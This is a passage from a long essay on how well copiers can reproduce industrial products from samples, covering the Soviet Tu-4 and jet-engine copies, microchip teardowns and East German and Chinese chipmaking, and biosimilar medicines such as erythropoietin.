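The best-known story about how literally the engineers took Stalin's order is that they copied a repair patch on the fuselage. Another is that they copied flak damage on the wings. Kerber said in 1991 that such stories were partly true. Smithsonian magazine accepts that they copied the patch and the interior paint scheme but treats the flak damage as exaggeration. Kerber also recalled that engineers needed a high-ranking general's permission to use Soviet parachutes. These are anecdotes, some of them from one participant many years later, but his explanation is believable. Tupolev's staff copied some features that they knew didn't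 matter so that nobody could report them to the police for disobeying Stalin, whereas the US Army tells its engineers to copy features they can't explain in case the features matter.

### Metric sheet and strength margins

The aluminium skin was one part the engineers could not copy exactly. Smithsonian magazine gives the skin's standard thickness as 1/16 inch, or 1.5875 mm. Soviet mills rolled metric sheet and could not switch to American sizes.

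Suppose the choice for one panel was between sheets of 1.5 mm and 1.8 mm. The thinner sheet is 5.5% lighter and can take 5.5% less load when something pulls on it. But thin panels under compression usually buckle before the metal itself gives way, and the load at which a flat panel buckles rises with the cube of its thickness:

(1.5 / 1.5875)³ ≈ 0.84

(1.8 / 1.5875)³ ≈ 1.46

The thinner panel would buckle at a load 16% lower than the original panel. The thicker one would hold 46% more but weigh 13% more. Rounding up everywhere would have reduced the bomber's range or bomb load, and rounding down everywhere might have caused parts of it to fail.

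They therefore had to work out how much strength each aluminium part needed before choosing a sheet, as Air & Space Forces Magazine describes. A calliper could not tell them this. They had to redo some of Boeing's design work, and they could do it because they had been designing metal aircraft for years. In the end the thickness of the Tu-4's skin ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 mm. (The original skin presumably varied as well, since 0.8 mm is only half of 1/16 inch.)

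Officials also had to relax the Soviet rules on strength margins, the extra load a structure must be able to bear beyond the largest expected in service. Otherwise the bureau would have had to redesign more of the aircraft. B-29s had been flying combat missions since June 1944 with nearly the same structure, which was some evidence that a smaller margin was enough. The Tu-4 prototype was about 340 kg heavier than the B-29, a difference of less than 1%.

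### Parts that Tupolev did not copy

Despite Stalin's order, Tupolev got permission to replace several important parts.

| B-29 part | What the Tu-4 had | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wright R-3350 engines | Shvetsov ASh-73TK engines | Soviet industry already had an engine of similar power |
| .50-calibre machine guns | 23 mm NS-23 cannon | The Soviet gun hit harder and had a longer range |
| Radio | A later model, from B-25 bombers supplied under Lend-Lease | The sets in the interned B-29s were older |
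| Device that identifies an aircraft to friendly forces | A different device | The American one was no use for identifying a Soviet aircraft |

Soviet factories also couldn't make tyres as large as the B-29's, so agents went abroad and bought some as war surplus.

The engine was the biggest of these substitutions. Soviet factories had built Wright engines under licence since the 1930s, including the nine-cylinder R-1820. Arkady Shvetsov developed that family into the eighteen-cylinder ASh-73TK, which produced 2,300 horsepower, against 2,200 for the American engine. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* describes the ASh-73TK as a Soviet design with cylinders similar to those of the licensed engine. Shvetsov's factories therefore already knew how to cast, machine and inspect such cylinders. They had learned this partly from Wright, which was paid to teach them, and did not have to work it out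 from the captured bombers' engines.

The new engine still gave trouble. It overheated, and propellers failed. On one flight an engine caught fire, and the test pilot, A. G. Vasil'chenko, ordered his crew to jump. Nine of the eleven men on board had jumped by the time the fire went out, and he landed the aircraft. Vladimir Rigmant, director of the Tupolev museum, told a panel in 2001 that "our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones". The Soviets hadn't copied the American engine, although CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, which reported the remark, gives the American fires as an example of flaws that they copied. A more likely explanation is that both countries rushed large new air-cooled engines into service, though the copied airframe around the engine may have contributed.

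The gunsights are much better evidence of what copiers can do with a sample. B-29 gunners sat behind plastic domes and aimed turrets elsewhere on the aircraft, and analogue computers made by General Electric corrected their aim. Western observers thought Soviet industry could not build this system, which contained parts and switches that Soviet factories had never made. A team under I. I. Toropov copied it, and the copy worked even after the bureau redesigned the turrets for heavier guns.

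### Buying the jet engines

In 1946 Rolls-Royce put two of its newest jet engines, the Derwent V and the larger Nene, up for sale. The British government wanted better relations with Moscow and let the Soviet Union buy them. *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman, 2020), an enthusiast's history, describes a Soviet delegation that spent most of December 1946 in Britain and visited seven manufacturers. The delegates included the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan, the engine designer Vladimir Klimov and a metallurgist. In January they reported to the Soviet leadership on Nimonic 80, a British alloy that resisted creep, so they knew this material was a concern before they had an engine to cut up.

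The Soviet government secretly decided on 15 February 1947 to copy both the Derwent and the Nene. The first ten Derwents left England five weeks later. The Soviet Union eventually bought about 30 Derwents and between 15 and 25 Nenes, enough for engineers to dismantle some and run others until they wore out.

The Soviets also had technical documentation for the engines, though accounts differ on how they got it. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* says that it came with the engines, while Placha Hetman says that Soviet intelligence obtained it. Neither says how much it covered. A manual for mechanics would have added little to what the Soviets could learn from the engines themselves, but a specification for making turbine blades could have saved them years. The trouble they then had with the blades suggests that they didn't get such a specification or couldn't follow it.

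In a popular story, one of the Soviet visitors walked through a British workshop in soft-soled shoes to pick up metal shavings. Even if this happened, it would have made little difference. A chemist could have learned what the alloy contained from a shaving, but also from a blade in any of the engines that Britain sold the Soviet Union a few months later.

Klimov's bureau drew up metric drawings of the Derwent and analysed its materials fairly quickly. Its copy, the RD-500, was running on a test stand by 31 December 1947. Finding a replacement for the British alloy Nimonic 80 was the difficult part. The bureau settled on the Soviet alloy KhN 80T, which matched Nimonic 80's high-temperature properties except for creep resistance.

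### Why the blades stretched

Metal under a moderate load stretches slightly and springs back when the load goes away. If the metal is hot enough, it also keeps stretching for as long as the load stays on. This permanent stretching, called creep, may be too small to notice over a few minutes.

Turbine blades get both the heat and the load. In the Derwent, the gas reaching the turbine was at about 850 °C, according to Placha Hetman. The RD-500 turned at up to 14,700 revolutions a minute, or 245 a second. The outward acceleration on a piece of metal at distance *r* from the axis is

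*a* = (2π × 245)² × *r*

For a blade 20 cm from the axis, a figure chosen for illustration, the acceleration is about 470,000 metres per second squared, or 48,000 times gravity. A 100-gram blade would pull on its root as hard as a weight of nearly five tonnes. If the blade were 8 cm long and crept by 1%, it would grow by 0.8 mm, and its tip might rub against the casing.

Creep is also very sensitive to temperature. In 1952 two American engineers, F. R. Larson and James Miller, showed that the formula metallurgists use for tempering steel also gives a fair estimate of how long a hot part lasts under a fixed load:

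*P* = *T* × (20 + log₁₀ *t*)

*T* is again the temperature in kelvin, and *t* is now the time in hours until the part breaks. Suppose a blade lasts 100 hours at 800 °C, or 1,073 K. *P* is then 1,073 × 22, or about 23,600. At 820 °C, the same *P* gives a life of only 40 hours. A copier who tests alloys for strength in a hot furnace, which takes minutes, can thus find two equally good and still choose one that fails after a week of flying. Finding the difference requires keeping samples under load in a furnace for hundreds of hours.

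Chemical analysis of a Nimonic blade didn't give the Soviets this resistance to creep, because much of it comes from how the maker heats and cools the metal. *Heat-Resistant Alloys and Steels*, from VIAM, the Soviet and now Russian institute for aviation materials, describes Nimonic 80 as the first nickel alloy to harden by precipitation. Besides nickel and chromium, it contains a little titanium and aluminium. In a typical treatment for such alloys, the maker heats the metal to nearly 1,100 °C to dissolve these two elements, cools it, and then holds it at around 700 °C for many hours. Tiny particles of a nickel compound form inside the metal and make it harder for layers of atoms to slide over one another.

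The size and spacing of the particles matter a great deal. Too few form if the second heating is too short, and if it is too hot or too long, the small particles merge into large ones with wide gaps between them. A chemist who dissolved a good blade and a bad one in acid would find the same elements in both. The particles are also too small to see with an ordinary light microscope, so a laboratory in 1947 could not simply cut open a British blade and look at them.

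At high temperatures, the metal's grains slide along their boundaries and atoms move more easily there, so a blade with many small grains usually creeps faster than one with a few large ones. But very large grains make the blade more likely to crack from repeated loading, so the maker has to find a compromise through forging and heat treatment. Traces of lead or bismuth, which a routine analysis could easily miss, can also weaken the boundaries.

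The Soviet factories had trouble with the metal's grain structure as well as with the alloy. About 30% of the RD-500's turbine blades failed inspection because the metal had recrystallised: new grains had replaced the ones the factory wanted. Histories of the engine describe these blades as castings, whereas VIAM says that manufacturers forged blades from Nimonic 80. If both are right, the copy differed from the original in both alloy and process. But metal usually recrystallises after it has been deformed, as it is in forging, so "casting" may be a loose word for a forged blade.

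Soviet metallurgists eventually developed good alloys of this type, among them the EI437 series. They had to work out how to melt and forge the alloys as well as what to put in them. VIAM did not get its first vacuum furnace, which keeps air away from the molten metal, until the mid-1950s. Decades later, researchers were still studying the heat treatment of one descendant for the blades of a helicopter engine (Lomberg, Letnikov and colleagues, 2016, *The Effect of Quenching Temperature on the Structure and Properties*).

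### From the RD-500 to the VK-1

The RD-500's first problem on the test stand was uneven combustion, which cracked the combustion chambers. Placha Hetman blames the problem on Soviet engineers' decision to simplify the fuel system. If so, the fault came from a change they had chosen to make. They fixed it in less than a year, and the engine passed a 100-hour state test in September 1948.

It never came close to that in service. The imported Derwents, by comparison, were supposed to run for 125 hours between overhauls. The copy's blades stretched dangerously, and workers had to adjust up to 40% of the early engines individually before delivery. But the copy gave about the same thrust as the imported engines and weighed only 14 kg more, so someone who compared the two on a test stand for an afternoon would have thought it a success.

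The factories got much better at making the Derwent copy. The first engines took about 20,000 hours of labour each. That fell to 7,900 by November 1948 and to about 4,700 by March 1949, close to the target of 4,000. (Placha Hetman dates the 7,900 figure to November 1947, but the first engine did not run until the end of that year.) Measuring a Derwent more closely could not have saved most of these hours. Workers and managers had to learn by building engines, and they built 859 before production stopped around 1950.

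The RD-45, a copy of the Nene, had similar trouble at first. Klimov's bureau then enlarged its combustion chambers and turbine to take in 45 kg of air a second instead of 41, and called the result the VK-1. The VK-1 produced 26.5 kN of thrust, about a fifth more than the Nene.

To do this, the bureau needed to know how the engine behaved outside the conditions Rolls-Royce had designed it for. According to a history from the United Engine Corporation, a Russian state-owned group, the bureau set up separate teams for combustion chambers, compressors and turbines, which designed and built most of their test rigs themselves. In May 1949, 27 months after the decision to copy the British engines, the government ordered the VK-1 into mass production with a service life of 100 hours. The order doesn't prove that engines lasted that long, but the VK-1 went on to power large numbers of MiG-15 fighters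 and Il-28 bombers.

### What the samples supplied

The claim that samples were enough is most convincing for the Tu-4's layout, structure and gunsights. Tupolev's own bomber was behind schedule when Stalin cancelled it. His engineers could settle thousands of design questions by examining a captured B-29 instead of arguing and testing, and they could check the copies against another. The jet engine samples also gave Soviet engineers a proven arrangement of compressor, combustion chambers and turbine when their own design, the TR-1, was doing badly.

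But the samples went to an industry that could already do most of the work of copying them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tu-4 BULL*, the Soviet Union had the world's largest force of four-engined bombers in 1940. It let this capability decline during the war and had perhaps 32 serviceable heavy bombers by 1945, but it still had the design bureaus and factories. Some of Tupolev's staff had experience with American aircraft, and Soviet pilots had flown American bombers for years. At Kazan, thousands of workers still had to learn new skills for the Tu-4, often working 12 to 14 hours a day.

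Klimov also had experience with foreign engines, having turned a licensed French design, the Hispano-Suiza 12Y, into a series of Soviet fighter engines in the 1930s. *Klimov* (Sukhanovsky, 2012), a biography approved by his old firm, says he believed that unthinking copying gave a quick leap forward and then left the copier behind again. The VK-1 fits that view, though an approved biography would be likely to credit him with it.

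An industry like this can often do without the maker's process knowledge because it has process knowledge of its own. Tupolev didn't need to know how Wright made the R-3350, or how an American mill rolled 1/16-inch sheet, because Soviet factories made other engines and other sheet that he could use instead. He only had to work out what else would change if he used them. The Soviet Union had no close enough substitute for Nimonic 80. It could make nickel alloys, but not yet one that would hold its shape for long enough in a turbine. A Pentagon panel that looked at jet engines and other industries in 1976 also thought know-how mattered more than the products.

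Toropov's gunsights fit this explanation less well, since Soviet industry had nothing like them either. I suspect the difference is how quickly the copier could find mistakes. An engineer who wired a gunsight wrongly could switch it on, see the turret point the wrong way, and compare the circuit with the one in the B-29 next door. A mistake in treating a turbine blade might take a hundred hours to show up, and comparing the blade with a British one wouldn't reveal it, because the two would look the same.

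## Copying microchips: visible layout, hidden fabrication process

An engineer can trace a microchip's circuit, as with the B-29's gunsight, but can only partly infer the chemistry and heat treatment it depends on from the finished part, as with a turbine blade. Someone copying the chip can therefore get the circuit right and still be unable to manufacture the chip at a reasonable cost.

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, and builds many identical chips on it in layers. For each layer, a machine shines light through a plate with that layer's pattern, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch material away, add more, or fire in atoms of elements such as boron, which change how silicon conducts electricity. Finally, the factory adds metal wiring on top, tests the chips, saws up the wafer and packages the chips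 that work.

### Taking a chip apart

Engineers must first remove the chip from its package, usually by dissolving the plastic in acid. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers, describes how they often sacrifice one sample by cutting down through all its layers. The cut edge shows each layer's material and thickness. According to *CRESS* (2026), a paper on how vulnerable chips are to this kind of study, the cut edge also reveals the technology node, or generation of manufacturing process.

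With other samples, they remove one layer at a time from the top down, using chemicals, polishing or a beam of ions, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. They have to keep the surface flat and stop before they damage the layer below. Each photograph covers only a small part of the chip, so software stitches them together, lines up the layers, and identifies the wires and transistors. Before software could do this, people did it by crawling over large printed photographs. The result is a netlist, which lists every logic gate and what it connects to.

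The equipment can cost millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues warn of a widening gap between academic research and the latest chips, which can have billions of transistors. But copying the layout doesn't require many samples. The factory prints every chip of a given version from the same masks, so the wires are always in the same places. Someone copying the layout mostly doesn't have to work out how much it may vary, as they would with the diameter of a steel pin.

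*Different die pictures*, a collection of chip photographs on an electronics forum, shows how much an observer can see on the MicroVAX 78032, a processor that the American computer company DEC released in 1985. The photographs show the large memory that holds its control instructions, the clock circuits, a copyright notice and what are probably the designers' initials. DEC also numbered its masks on the chip. The numbers go up to 11, but only eight masks are directly visible, so the photographer had to assume that DEC had used others. Those other masks may have controlled where atoms were added to the silicon, a step that often leaves no outline visible under an ordinary microscope.

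### What the layers leave out

A laboratory can find many of those atoms by drilling slowly into the chip and measuring its composition at each depth. The depth at which they are most concentrated indicates how hard the factory's machine fired them in, and their total number indicates the dose. The factory then heats the wafer to repair the damaged crystal, a step called annealing, and this spreads the atoms out. Roughly,

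*s*² = *s*₀² + 2 × (*K*₁*t*₁ + *K*₂*t*₂ + …)

Here *s*₀ is the width of the implanted layer before heating and *s* is its width in the finished chip. Each term in the brackets stands for one heating step, where *t* is how long the step took and *K* is the rate at which the atoms spread at that temperature. If *s*₀ was 0.05 micrometres and *s* is 0.15, the terms in the brackets must add up to 0.01. One long step could give that total, and so could six short ones at different temperatures.

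As with the tempered steel, the copier learns the total effect of the heating but not the individual steps. Each heating step in chipmaking also affects everything already on the wafer. For example, one step may grow a layer of oxide and also spread the atoms from three earlier implants. A copier can therefore reproduce the total effect in one layer and still get it wrong in another.

A modern chip fabrication process has hundreds of steps. Someone copying a chip can infer some of their order, because a layer is usually made after the one beneath it. Most cleaning and inspection steps leave no trace in the finished chip. Sodium, for example, can make transistors unreliable. An analysis may show that the chip contains very little of it, but not how the factory kept it out of its water, gases and furnaces. The chip also doesn't show how often workers cleaned an etching machine, or how they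 adjusted one that had begun to drift.

The 78032 has resistors and transistors along its edges that DEC appears to have put there only for testing. Anyone can photograph them, but the photographs don't show which readings DEC accepted or what its engineers changed when a reading was wrong. Mistakes also take a long time to show up, because a wafer can spend weeks in the factory before anyone can test a complete chip.

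### One layout in two factories

The share of chips that work is called the yield. A speck of dust or a flaw in the crystal can ruin a chip, and a simple formula estimates how many escape:

*Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*)

*A* is the chip's area and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. If defects land at random, a chip has *A* × *D* of them on average, and the formula gives the probability that it has none.

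The 78032 measures 8.7 by 8.6 mm, or about 0.75 square centimetres. Suppose three factories have exact copies of its masks and use wafers 100 mm across, each holding about 70 of these chips.

| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield | Working chips per wafer | Wafers needed for 1,000 working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 33 | 30 |
| 3 | 11% | 7 | 135 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 1.7 | 600 |

The dirtiest factory has five times as many defects as the cleanest and needs twenty times as many wafers. This gap grows with the size of the chip. If the chip had a quarter of the area, the cleanest factory would have a yield of 83% and the dirtiest 39%, so a mediocre factory can make simple chips at a tolerable cost and still fail with a large processor. Real defects tend to cluster, which usually makes yields better than the formula predicts, but the formula leaves out mistakes that ruin a whole wafer, such as a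 furnace at the wrong temperature.

Customers receive only the chips that passed testing. A chip from the dirtiest factory may work as well as one from the cleanest, and taking it apart would not reveal that the factory had thrown away forty others that failed.

### East Germany's copy of a DEC processor

On 14 August 1989, East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, received a sample of a new 32-bit processor, the U80701. Chess Programming Wiki's *VEB Mikroelektronik Erfurt* has a photograph of the ceremony and notes that engineers developed the chip by reverse engineering the MicroVAX 78032. The original had come out about four years earlier. The Berlin Wall opened less than three months after the ceremony, and the U80701 never had a long production run.

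DEC had tried to protect the design. According to Microsoft Research, it was the first company to register a chip under a 1984 American law protecting chip layouts. The law did not prevent copying in East Germany. Besides the chip itself, copiers could also work from DEC's own technical journal, which in March 1986 described the processor at length, including its main blocks, its transistor count of 125,000 and the type of fabrication process.

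Gerhard Barkleit (1997), a physicist who had worked at East Germany's microelectronics research centre in Dresden, describes in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* how the industry made such copies, a process engineers called "re-inventing". They got hold of at least one Western chip and analysed its logic. Most of the remaining work was finding a way to mass-produce it on the equipment they had. Much of that equipment was also Western and had reached East Germany in breach of export controls. Officials removed the nameplates and descriptions from the machines to hide from the engineers who had made or supplied them. This fooled hardly anyone, but it can't have helped the engineers get the machines to work well.

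A 1977 study for the ruling party's Central Committee estimated that the country was six to seven years behind in memory chips and microprocessors, and up to nine years behind in the machines for making them. Its equipment was between a tenth and a third as productive as the world's best, and its costs were five to ten times as high. The state invested about 14 billion marks between 1977 and 1988, but at the end of that period specialists still put the lag at five to seven years. Barkleit takes these figures from a dissertation written at the party's own academy, which had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

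A 64-kilobit memory chip provides the clearest evidence that the circuit was not the main obstacle. The Japanese company Toshiba secretly licensed the chip to East Germany and supplied complete documentation, but the factory in Erfurt still scrapped so many chips in 1987 that officials feared for the following year's economic plan. The case isn't a perfect test, because Toshiba had altered the design so that nobody could trace it, and Barkleit says the changes made it harder to start production. But when Toshiba broke off the relationship, the secret police looked for ways to get data from Toshiba's own production of 64- and 256-kilobit chips, although the chips themselves would have been much easier to get.

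The research centre in Dresden developed a one-megabit memory chip, the U61000, but it came late. Marotz (2021) reports in *On the way to world class*, an article for Berlin's DDR Museum, that East Germany's leaders first saw it in 1988, when Western companies were already developing a four-megabit chip. Barkleit says the centre's transfer to the optics manufacturer Carl Zeiss Jena in 1986 at first slowed important projects.

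Poor equipment explains much of the lag. The government had also cut investment in electronics sharply in the early 1970s, just as the West was expanding. Barkleit mostly blames the decision to develop both designs and manufacturing technology alone, without the international division of labour that Western companies relied on. Copying also adds a delay, because the copier can't start until the original is on sale, and by then its maker is working on the next one. DEC already had a successor to the 78032, the CVAX. East German engineers took that apart too and found a message on it in Russian, which Barkleit translates as a question about when they would finally stop stealing.

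By the mid-1980s, according to Barkleit, re-inventing the most advanced memory chips took more effort than designing new ones. A microscope was no longer enough, and engineers needed elaborate electrical measurements to work out how a chip functioned and how its maker had produced it.

### What the Soviet bloc bought

The Soviet bloc acquired Western chip-making equipment as well as sample chips. The CIA's 1982 account, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), describes hundreds of pieces of equipment covering every stage of production. Some of it was bought legally, but much of it was acquired illegally.

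| Stage | Examples of equipment acquired |
|---|---|
| Preparing wafers | Crystal pullers, slicers, polishing units |
| Making masks | Design software, pattern generators, electron-beam machines |
| Making the chips | Mask aligners, furnaces, ion implanters, etchers |
| Assembly and testing | Bonders, probe testers, final test equipment |

A machine of this kind contains some of its maker's process knowledge. An ion implanter, for example, controls the dose and energy of the atoms it fires, so the buyer doesn't have to invent a way to do that but still has to find the right settings for a particular chip. The CIA also reported that the Soviet Union wanted Western help to build two or three plants for polysilicon, the purified silicon from which wafers are made, help that captured chips could not have provided. The Pentagon's 1976 panel had ranked know-how above products for semiconductors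 too.

The CIA estimated that the equipment and know-how, if combined, could meet all the Soviet military's needs for high-quality microelectronics. That is a big condition, given what happened in Erfurt, and the Reagan administration was using the CIA's findings to argue for tighter export controls. The CIA was more careful about ball bearings for missiles. It thought Soviet factories could probably have made precise enough bearings on their own grinding machines, but only slowly and by rejecting an abnormally large share. American grinding machines mainly improved their yield.

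The same report contains good evidence that copying designs was valuable. From 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies developed the Ryad family of computers, patterning its architecture on IBM's System/360 and 370. IBM had already shown that these machines worked, had many uses and could be serviced in the field. According to the CIA, following IBM removed many of the risks of developing a new range and saved a lot of labour and time. It also meant that software written for IBM's machines could be useful.

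Copying saved work mostly in design. The CIA says that production and software problems had long limited Soviet computing, and Soviet engineers could not learn how to solve the production problems by studying an IBM machine. DEC likewise spent 20 months getting from the first requirements for its processor to a set of masks. Someone copying the processor could avoid many of the wrong turns DEC might have taken in that time, but would still have to reduce the defects in manufacturing.

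### SMIC's 7-nanometre chip

In 2022 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a chip from a Bitcoin-mining machine and found that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had made it with a 7-nanometre-class process. The last SMIC process TechInsights had seen was a 14-nanometre one. These names refer to generations and no longer correspond to any one dimension on the chip. Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* reports that TechInsights classified the process by the size of its standard cells, the small blocks from which designers build logic circuits. SMIC's cells were in the same class as those of Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, although parts of its transistors and wiring were more widely spaced.

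This was strong evidence that SMIC could make such structures, but it did not show which machines SMIC had used. Abt, answering customers' questions for TechInsights in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, says that the analysis reveals structures, materials and dimensions but can't identify the tools. Yet TechInsights headed another page *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*. A teardown can't confirm that, because SMIC could have used older Western machines that it already owned. Below the heading, TechInsights says only that sanctions restricted access to the most advanced equipment.

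The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength is short enough to print very fine patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength about fourteen times as long. A factory can make 7-nanometre features with DUV, typically by splitting a dense layer into several patterns and printing them one after another. This adds steps, and the small losses at each step accumulate. If each of 500 steps ruins one chip in a thousand, only 61% survive.

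TechInsights could not count the chips SMIC had thrown away. Abt expected SMIC's production capacity to be very limited, but he based this on the difficulty of working without EUV, not on anything in the sample. A year later Huawei was selling phones with 7-nanometre-class SMIC processors, which nobody could have predicted from the mining chip alone.

It is also unclear how SMIC learned to make the chip. According to PhoneArena's *China's largest foundry raises alarm with production of basic 7nm SoCs*, TechInsights thought from its first images that the process was a close copy of TSMC's, and TSMC had twice sued SMIC for copying its technology. The similarity could come from studying TSMC's chips, from former employees or documents, or from both companies solving the same problem in the same way. TechInsights sells an analysis of SMIC's process flow, so specialists can evidently infer much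 of the sequence of steps from a sample, and SMIC's engineers could presumably do the same with a TSMC chip. They at least knew that 7-nanometre chips could be made without EUV, because TSMC had made its first ones that way.

### Rebuilding an EUV machine

Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China. But Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The report relies largely on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, who said the machine generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip.

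The Soviet copiers of the B-29 had complete aircraft but no help from Boeing's engineers. The team in Shenzhen had no complete EUV machine from ASML, but it included former ASML engineers, some recently retired, who worked under false names. It took components from older ASML equipment and bought others second-hand. About 100 recent graduates disassembled and reassembled parts of EUV and DUV machines while cameras filmed their desks, and they got bonuses if they succeeded. Reuters' sources said that reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

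An EUV machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which produces a plasma at about 200,000 °C. Mirrors focus the plasma's light. Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML's optics, takes months to make these mirrors, and the Chinese team's main difficulty has been getting comparable ones. A former ASML engineer may know what a mirror has to do without knowing how Zeiss polishes it. The team also failed to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus, and made its prototype many times larger to get more power.

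Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China has an advantage because commercial EUV already exists, so its engineers "aren't starting from zero". ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and took about 18 years to go from that to commercial chips. For much of that time, it was uncertain whether the technology would ever be practical. The Chinese government wants working chips from its prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. If they are right, China will have gone from prototype to working chips in about five years. That would strongly support Koch's point, though making a working chip is easier than building a machine that a factory can run profitably all day.

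In 2026 Reuters reported that China had started producing its own immersion DUV machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The EUV prototype remained years from production. Chinese chipmakers were still buying large numbers of DUV machines from ASML, and China accounted for about 16% of the company's sales in the first half of the year.

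## Biological medicines and the warhead material Fogbank

Medicines that come from living cells are less uniform than microchips, which have the same circuit in every chip of a version. The molecules in a single vial differ from one another, and the mix changes from batch to batch, so a copier has to aim for a range. Companies still make approved near-copies of these medicines without learning how the original maker produces them. The US government, however, had great trouble remaking Fogbank, a nuclear warhead material that its own plant had produced in the 1980s.

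### Why a protein has no exact formula

An aspirin molecule has 21 atoms, always arranged the same way. A chemist who knows the formula can make the molecule by a different route, and a laboratory can confirm that it is the same. A company selling such a copy, called a generic, mostly has to show that the copy delivers as much of the drug into the blood as the original does.

Biological products are large, complex molecules produced in living systems, according to JD Supra's *FDA Moves to Streamline Biosimilar Development*. Under US law, a copy can be approved as a biosimilar if it is highly similar to the original and has no clinically meaningful differences in safety, purity or potency. The standard is similarity because nobody, including the original maker, can make an identical copy.

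One such medicine is erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. People with kidney disease often have too little of it, so companies manufacture it in hamster cells that carry the human gene. The gene determines the protein part of the molecule. This part is a chain of 165 amino acids and is easy to copy. But the cell also attaches branching chains of sugars at four points on the protein, and these make up about 40% of the molecule's weight. Enzymes build the chains one sugar at a time and don't always finish. If each of the four points could carry any of ten chains, one vial could contain 10,000 (10⁴) versions of the molecule.

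The sugars affect how well the medicine works. Many of the sugar chains end in sialic acid. Without it, the next sugar along is exposed, and receptors in the liver bind the molecule and remove it from the blood within minutes. Erythropoietin that has lost all its sialic acid is more active than the normal hormone in a dish of cells but does almost nothing in a patient. A copier who tested only on cells would therefore choose the wrong version. The American company Amgen used the same effect to improve the hormone in its drug Aranesp, which has two extra sugar chains and stays in the blood about three times as long.

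The mix of sugars depends on which cells the maker uses and on temperature, acidity, nutrients and the time of harvest. Ammonia, which the cells give off as waste, reduces the amount of sialic acid. The maker grows every batch from a frozen stock of cells that all descend from one cell, and it doesn't sell that stock, so a copier has to start with different cells.

### Matching the original's batches

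A biosimilar maker first buys as many separate batches of the original medicine as it can, often over several years. It then measures dozens of properties of each batch. Mass spectrometers identify the amino acids and sugars, other instruments separate the molecules by electrical charge, and tests on cells measure activity. As with the steel pin, the copier has to estimate the original maker's range for each property from a limited number of samples.

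In draft guidance from 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended comparing at least ten batches of the original with six to ten of the copy. For many properties, the copier can set a range, the original's average plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation, and show that most of the copy's batches, for example 90%, fall within it. The multiple should be smaller for properties that matter more to patients. The copier therefore needs to know which properties those are, and it can't learn this by measuring batches.

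The copier then designs its own process to fit the range. It puts the gene into its own cells, grows thousands of colonies, and keeps those that make the protein with sugars closest to the original's. Changing the growing conditions can bring the sugars closer still. For instance, some of the enzymes that add sugars need manganese, so a little more of it in the nutrients can make the sugar chains more complete. Purification can remove some unwanted versions of the protein. The final settings may be very different from the original maker's, and the copier will probably never find out whether they are.

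The original can also change while the copier is studying it. In *Acceptable changes in quality attributes of glycosylated biopharmaceuticals* (2011), Schiestl and colleagues tested batches of three medicines bought over several years: Aranesp, the antibody rituximab, and the arthritis drug Enbrel. They found abrupt shifts, which they attributed to changes in manufacturing. In Enbrel, one common sugar chain fell from about 50% of the total to about 30%. In rituximab, a form of the sugar chain without the sugar fucose became about three times as common, and the newer batches were more potent in a laboratory test of how well the antibody gets immune cells to kill target cells. The medicines stayed on sale with the same labels, so regulators had evidently accepted the changes.

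Schiestl worked for Sandoz, which makes biosimilars and so benefits if people know that originals vary. But any competitor can buy the same batches and check the results. Kim and colleagues at Samsung Bioepis, another biosimilar maker, later reported a similar shift in the breast cancer antibody Herceptin in *Drifts in ADCC-Related Quality Attributes of Herceptin* (2017).

A shift like this can mislead a copier who pools all the batches. If the level of the sugar chain were 50% in half the Enbrel batches and 30% in the other half, the average would be 40% and the standard deviation ten percentage points. A copy with 40% would be in the middle of the range but unlike any batch the maker had sold. The copier would do better to identify the two versions and match one of them.

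When a maker changes its own process, regulators often accept laboratory comparisons of batches made before and after the change, without a new trial in patients. Biosimilar makers have argued, reasonably, that similar evidence should be enough for them, but this evidence is somewhat weaker for a copy. The original maker usually keeps the same cells, changes only a few steps, and has records of how earlier batches performed. A copier uses new cells and a new process, so there are more ways for its product to differ in something nobody has measured.

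### Immune reactions to Eprex

A change that seems minor can do serious harm. Johnson & Johnson sold the hormone erythropoietin outside the United States as Eprex. Until 1998, Eprex contained albumin, a protein from human blood that kept the hormone stable. European regulators worried that blood products could transmit the human form of mad cow disease, so the company replaced the albumin with the detergent polysorbate 80 and an amino acid, leaving the hormone unchanged.

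Some patients then developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and their own erythropoietin. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red blood cells, so they needed transfusions. In *Pure Red-Cell Aplasia and Epoetin Therapy*, Bennett and colleagues (2004) counted 175 cases among people who took Eprex between January 1998 and April 2004. They estimated 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years for Eprex without albumin, 6 for Eprex with albumin, and 0.2 for Epogen, an American brand of the same hormone.

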